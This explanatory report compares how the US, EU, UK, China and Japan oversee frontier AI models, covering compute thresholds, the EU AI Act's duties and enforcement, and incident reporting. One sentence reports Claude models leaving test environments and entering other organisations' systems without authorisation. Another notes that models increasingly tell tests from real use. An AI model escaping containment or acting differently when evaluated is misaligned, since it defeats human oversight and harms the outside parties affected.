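# How the US, EU, UK, China and Japan Oversee the Most Advanced AI

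## Frontier AI and the ways a government can oversee it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current models can write software, answer expert questions, draft documents and find security holes in computer systems. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them. Since 2023 governments have treated these models as a separate problem from other AI, because one very capable model could help many people do serious harm, unlike a spam filter or a recruitment tool. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan all now oversee frontier models in some form, but their methods differ widely.

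In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for special treatment of frontier models, which they defined as highly capable models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to put the public at severe risk. They also explained why ordinary product rules fit such models badly. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, which is a reason to test a model before release. Because misuse of a released model is hard to prevent and capabilities spread, there is also reason to act before anyone can copy the model.

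*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives a more recent and even looser definition of frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". An official could not use either definition to decide whether a borderline model counts, so each government that writes rules has to draw its own legal boundary.

### The basic terms

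A developer is the company that trains a model, such as OpenAI for GPT-5.6 or Anthropic for Claude. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts a model, which would include a firm building medical software on top of Claude. The corresponding term in EU law is "provider", which means the company that places a model on the market.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it marks that figure as speculative.

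Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is a rough guide to ability. On Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute but scored higher on Epoch's capabilities index (139 against 126). According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate compute, but an official who wants the true figure needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

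Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Users reach a closed model through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can switch it off, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the strongest open-weight model in cyber capabilities in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was at about the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

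Pre-release access means giving a government body a model to test before the public can use it. Under a US framework of June 2026, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could still miss a dangerous capability before release.

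Incident reporting means telling an authority about a serious harm or near miss involving a model, usually within a deadline. Anthropic has already disclosed four such incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. California generally allows 15 days for reporting, while laws due to apply in New York and Illinois next year allow 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

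### The instruments

A government can choose among eight main instruments, and most governments combine several. The instruments differ mostly in what the authority can do when a developer refuses to comply.

Legal duties are the most familiar form of oversight. A legislature requires developers to take steps such as assessing risks or securing a model against theft, and a regulator can penalise those who do not. The EU's AI Act works this way. The European Commission's AI Office is among the bodies that enforce it, as The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* explains.

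Licensing goes further, because a developer may not release a model until an authority permits it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed it in 2023 as one way to make developers comply with safety standards. The current US administration has rejected the idea. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, says that its framework must not be read as authorising any mandatory licence or clearance before release.

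Disclosure laws require less of developers. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for AI companies and their business partners. A safety framework describes what a developer will do if its models reach certain levels of danger. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. Disclosure laws let companies decide much of what they publish, but allow outsiders to examine it.

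Filing and registration rules also require companies to disclose details of their models or services, but to an authority and not necessarily to the public. The authority can then see who is offering what. China requires registration of algorithms as part of what *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) describes as a mandatory, state-centred model. Where an authority can refuse a filing and the company cannot launch until it is accepted, the rule works much like a licence.

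In state testing, government staff examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known example. Its first trends report, in December 2025, brought together evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Testing takes money and specialists. The Associated Press (2026) puts the budget of the equivalent US body at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Testing alone also doesn't give a government the power to act on what it finds, so a tester without legal powers can only warn about alarming results.

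Voluntary commitments are promises that no law requires a company to make. President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed a recent example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it.

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends a technology abroad or makes it available to foreigners. Governments designed them for goods and technical knowledge with military uses. Applying them to AI model access is new, and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the legal theory behind it novel.

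Liability works through the courts, usually after harm has occurred. It can fall on users. Executive Order 14409, for example, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It can also fall on companies. *2026全球AI立法大变局* (Liu Zhong and Li Weimin, 2026), a survey of new AI legislation, describes a bill in the US Congress that would let individuals sue the operators of chatbots. That bill concerns consumer protection more than catastrophic risk, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy for harm too large for the company to pay for.

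### Who decides, and what a refusal costs

Under a duty to manage risk, the company decides whether to release a model and the regulator can punish it later for a careless assessment, whereas a licence to release requires the company to wait for permission. People often confuse the two because both make a developer examine a model before the public gets it. A duty is quicker, but the public bears the risk of a mistake until the regulator notices. Licensing delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it needs an office competent to judge systems whose capabilities, as Bengio and colleagues note, even their developers often fail to predict.

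One policy instrument can also have the effect of another. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the White House had disclaimed any licensing of releases, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Mayer Brown recounts. Although the order legally restricted only exports to foreign persons, no customer in any country could use the models without the government's consent until the department began to grant exemptions.

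The word "voluntary" also covers different situations. The accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps a tougher law later. The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

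The pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but the government has leverage over developers because it also grants export licences and buys software. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions, and TechTarget raised the same concern about companies that bid for federal contracts.

Events that month made the doubts look reasonable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions only after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government, and that the department kept the option of reimposing them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not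 "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but it had just seen a competitor's models go offline around the world.

Japan's government lacks such leverage. Its 2025 AI law lets it investigate providers and give them guidance, but the providers can choose whether to answer. According to Infobae, some did not cooperate, and officials acknowledge this in their draft of a stricter law.

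A scheme can also be designed to start as voluntary and later become mandatory. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the process had been shown to work, models would have to be reviewed before reaching the market, according to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026).

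### Where the developers are

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Counts of models are less lopsided. Stanford HAI lists 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones for 2025. Over a longer period, Epoch AI attributes more than half of known large-scale models to the United States and a quarter to China. It attributes 45 models to the European Union and 42 to the United Kingdom.

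Those last two figures make Europe look somewhat stronger than it is. Google DeepMind has an American owner and a chief executive who works in London. Epoch lists it under both countries, and it probably accounts for much of the British total. The EU has its own developers, such as Mistral in France, but Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch's index, while a Google model released the same week scored 143.

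The EU, UK and Japan mostly oversee products that companies build elsewhere, which limits what they can do. The US and China have the developers' staff and offices within reach, so they can ask for a model early or stop it from leaving the country. An importing government controls little beyond access to its own market. Japan's draft law, for example, would cover foreign companies whose advanced services have enough users in Japan to pose a risk, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. An importing government's strongest sanction, shutting a product out, would also deprive the country's own businesses of it. Even this control is weaker for open-weight models, because users can run them without an account that a company could suspend.

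An importing country can also lose access to a model through no decision of its own. When the American restrictions of June 2026 took Anthropic's models offline everywhere, some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI, Sobhan reports. Japan's government also wants to depend less on models from particular countries, while getting early access to new foreign models, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*. These aims conflict a little, because early access depends on the goodwill of the companies that Japan hopes to need less.

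### From the first pledges to the rules of 2026

The White House announced the first voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, and that November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul and Paris followed. The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024. The United States changed course in January 2025, when Trump revoked the previous administration's AI safety order, and that December a further order directed officials to challenge state AI laws, as IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026) recounts. Japan's law of May 2025 was likewise meant mainly to promote AI. Governments became stricter in 2026. California's law took effect in January, as did an amendment that brought AI into China's Cybersecurity Law. The American review framework and the restrictions on Anthropic came in June, and the Commission's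 enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The White House accord followed in September. On 27 November a Japanese government panel proposed penalties, and three days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. The EU, however, postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, a separate part of the Act, from August 2026 to December 2027.

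As of early December 2026, each of the five jurisdictions has its own main way of overseeing frontier AI. The European Union imposes legal duties, which the AI Office enforces for the most capable general-purpose models. The US federal government invites developers to a voluntary review and keeps export controls in reserve. The United Kingdom tests models through AISI and has no dedicated AI law. China requires companies to register with the state, which then continues to supervise their systems. Japan has relied on cooperation under its 2025 law, but now plans to penalise companies that ignore a government order.

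## Which models the rules cover

Officials and lawmakers have decided which models, developers or services their rules cover based on training compute, measured capability, company revenue, the number of local users, and whether the public can use a service. These criteria often give different results, so a developer can face strict duties for a model in the EU and none for the same model in California.

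### The test in each jurisdiction

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute used, which are listed in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024).

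Providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the argument fails, the full duties apply from the date the model reached the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose and so subject to the lighter duties.

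California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's main one. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Trump has since revoked that order. California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. It applies as soon as a developer starts training a model for which it intends to use that much computing power.

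In California, a developer's duties then depend on its revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties. Smaller developers still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. New York adopted both of California's figures when it amended its RAISE Act, but it exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois uses the same two figures.

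Revenue is an odd measure of danger, since a start-up that has raised billions to train a model but has few customers would count as small. Drafters in Congress seem to have noticed this. A federal draft of June 2026 used the $500 million test, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, adds a spending test. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and calls a developer "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because the bill requires both, a company with no revenue would stay out of the higher tiers however much it spent. These numbers could still change.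 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the sponsors were revising the bill in late November and had not released the new text.

The voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409 selects models by their cyber capability rather than by compute or revenue. The White House told agencies to develop classified benchmarks of that capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and narrow criteria could leave gaps. A company can't tell from the order whether its model is covered, but it can ask the government during development. Because the test considers only cyber capability, it would not cover a model that was mediocre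 at hacking but good at helping to design a pathogen.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also go through a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The measures set no compute threshold, so a modest public chatbot can be covered while a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory is exempt.

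Japan's draft of November 2026 would cover high-performing services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Training compute is one possible measure of performance. The draft sets no minimum number of users and excludes services with no intended users in Japan and no other link to the country, Infobae reports. The UK has no statutory test because it has no dedicated AI law. The models AISI examines depend on its priorities and on what developers agree to show it.

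### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model processes. The formula multiplies by 6 because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

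Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and well below the American one. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI lists.

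| Rule | What brings a model in | Model at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Model at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP unless the provider rebuts the presumption, or designation by the Commission | Covered | Covered |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Over 10^26 operations; higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending | Not covered | Covered |
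| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Score on classified cyber benchmarks | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |
| China's generative AI measures | Service open to the public in mainland China | Depends on who can use it | Depends on who can use it |
| Japan's draft | High capability and enough users in Japan | Depends on capability and users | Depends on capability and users |
| United Kingdom | No statutory test | No legal category | No legal category |

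The formula covers only the main training run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on that run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the state laws apply, but an outsider who knew only the model's size and data would estimate that it fell below the threshold.

### Hard cases

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. A distilled model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The replacement text, in the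 New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law. The European Commission can already designate a small model if it turns out to be capable enough.

Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long stretch of text before it answers, and none of the compute thresholds counts the operations this takes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, from Epoch AI's data, that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the model before it in pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably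 trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds do count reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, so they capture part of the change. A capability test can capture more of it if the testers let the model work on a problem for as long as a determined attacker would.

Open-weight models raise the question of who is responsible once someone has changed them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third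 of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

For Llama 3.1, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use more compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold before the presumption applied, and few will. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that a modifier who did would take on every systemic-risk duty, including notification. The rule protects the many firms that adapt open models for ordinary purposes, but it is poorly suited to preventing misuse, because stripping out a model's safety training takes only a brief fine-tuning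 run. The Commission could still treat a smaller change as significant, since it judges each case separately and its guidelines are not binding law.

The state laws take a similar approach. New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so someone who lightly retrains a downloaded model probably doesn't qualify.

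A developer may also keep its strongest model for its own staff. American laws cover such models more broadly than the others do. California's law applies from the start of training, whether or not the model is released, and requires large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. In the EU, duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes the code for a commercial product might therefore count. A model used only for research probably would not, and it would also fall outside China's measures, which cover services to the public, and Japan's draft, since it would have no Japanese users.

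### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate the figure in advance, so it knows before spending any money whether a law will apply. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

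Compute also tracks ability reasonably well. Epoch AI used this relationship to estimate the undisclosed compute of some models from their test scores. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier model from a small one, but too rough to classify a model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In addition to the models it placed above that threshold, Epoch found 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out.

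Critics object that compute predicts ability less well over time, because developers learn to get more out of each operation. Epoch's estimates put GPT-4 above the EU threshold and DeepSeek-R1, the better model, below it. The GPT-5 case also supports this objection. A fixed threshold therefore misses some capable new models while still covering old ones that hardly anyone would now call frontier.

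The number of models above a fixed line also keeps growing. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a list that ends in mid-2025. They include Inflection-2, a 2023 model that only just reached the line, and models from Mistral, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two of those were above 10^26, Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. The American line of 10^26 was thus much closer to what most people mean by the frontier.

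Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. The central projection assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, raising a threshold tenfold would offset only about 18 months of growth. The projection may be too high, because GPT-5 later broke the pattern of ever larger pretraining runs.

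Some lawmakers have prepared for these problems better than others. The AI Act obliges the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary. The Commission's research arm published studies on compute thresholds and on a model's reach in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), but the threshold was still 10^25 operations in the July 2026 version of the Act. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official could act if too many harmless models crossed the thresholds, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

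Compute works better for deciding which developers must report to regulators than for deciding which models are dangerous. The EU comes closest to using it this way, because a provider can argue that its model should not be covered and the Commission can add a model that the compute threshold missed. This approach also requires the most of officials, who need the technical skill to judge providers' arguments and spot capable models that nobody has reported.

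## Legal duties enforced by a regulator: the European Union

A company can release a frontier model in the EU without needing permission, but it must first assess the model's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test the model. The Commission can also tell the provider to change or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider.

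### The duties in the Act

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

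The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, which reproduces the legal text, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using the model. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware that runs it against attack.

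The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms these duties are meant to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control over a model.

The legal text is short and leaves a lot undefined. For example, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which could mean protection against ordinary criminals or against a foreign intelligence service.

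### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025 (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security, which contains ten commitments, is only for models with systemic risk.

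Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company starts by writing a safety and security framework. For each major risk, the framework defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and the protections the company would need at each one. A tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network without help. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must estimate when one of its models will reach it. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

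The company then assesses the model itself. It lists the risks, writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm, runs tests, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It must add a safety margin because tests can underestimate what a model can do and users may find ways around its protections. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added protections and assessed the risks again.

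The results go into a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. It also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

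A model could be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office has all this evidence. The report is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late if the company supplies an interim version without delay.

Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows what an attacker could do after getting past the protections. Signatories don't have to provide this access if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

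The Code's security commitment does not require a company to protect a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so this exemption could soon cover many models still in commercial use.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines that depend on the harm. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and they also apply when the company has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

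| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that its model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach. Its initial report is due by 6 March and must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, the first by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 May, it must file a final report, including an analysis of the root cause, by 30 June.

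These deadlines are stricter than California's general limit of 15 days, except for the least urgent group of harms. But companies still have to decide what counts as a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins criticises the Code for leaving the reporting criteria open, which gives providers some leeway.

Companies have similar leeway over risk. Each company defines its own risk tiers, chooses its own safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, it must give the AI Office its reasons in writing, so how well the system works depends on whether officials can recognise a weak argument.

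### Who signed, and what signing changes

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that it formally recognises for this purpose. Other companies must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta therefore has to design and defend its own method, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright.

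Signing the Code gives a company limited legal protection. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, whereas meeting a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which would probably help a company that had tried to keep them but not one that had signed and then ignored them.

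### How the Commission enforces the duties

*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says that formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

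If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says that the office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and that the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

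Procedural rules of July 2026 make this power much stronger than ordinary customer access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the source code, the model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't watch how they test its model.

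According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then request that a provider take steps to comply with the basic duties, take steps to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it needs to be able to test models. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Although these measures are called "requests" in the Act, a provider can be fined for ignoring one.

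In an emergency, the Commission doesn't have to go through these steps in order. The July rules let it impose interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can block a model's release if an infringement appears likely on a first look at the evidence (a "prima facie" infringement). The EU doesn't license frontier models, but this power could temporarily have the same effect on a particular model as refusing it a licence.

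### The maximum fine

The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. It applies to providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, and to those that withhold information, refuse access to a model or ignore a requested measure. Press reports have given the maximum as both 3% and 7% of turnover, but the 7% figure does not apply to general-purpose models.

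The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with €100 million, the ceiling would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

The higher figure comes from another part of the Act, which covers prohibited practices such as social scoring and manipulative AI systems. Fines for these can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the National Law Review. A frontier developer could also be fined that much for a banned product or use, but not for failing to manage the risks of its model.

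Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible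 for technology, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

Accounts also differ on how many companies received each type of request. Mondaq says that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen gave figures of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, spoke of more than 30 companies "in two main areas", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, so the figure of 30 is the total for both groups.

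The safety questions, sent to the companies with the most advanced models, covered security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor a model after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation and how long to allow for it. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues, Mondaq reports.

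Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", Article 91 obliges providers of AI models to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer simple requests about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots.

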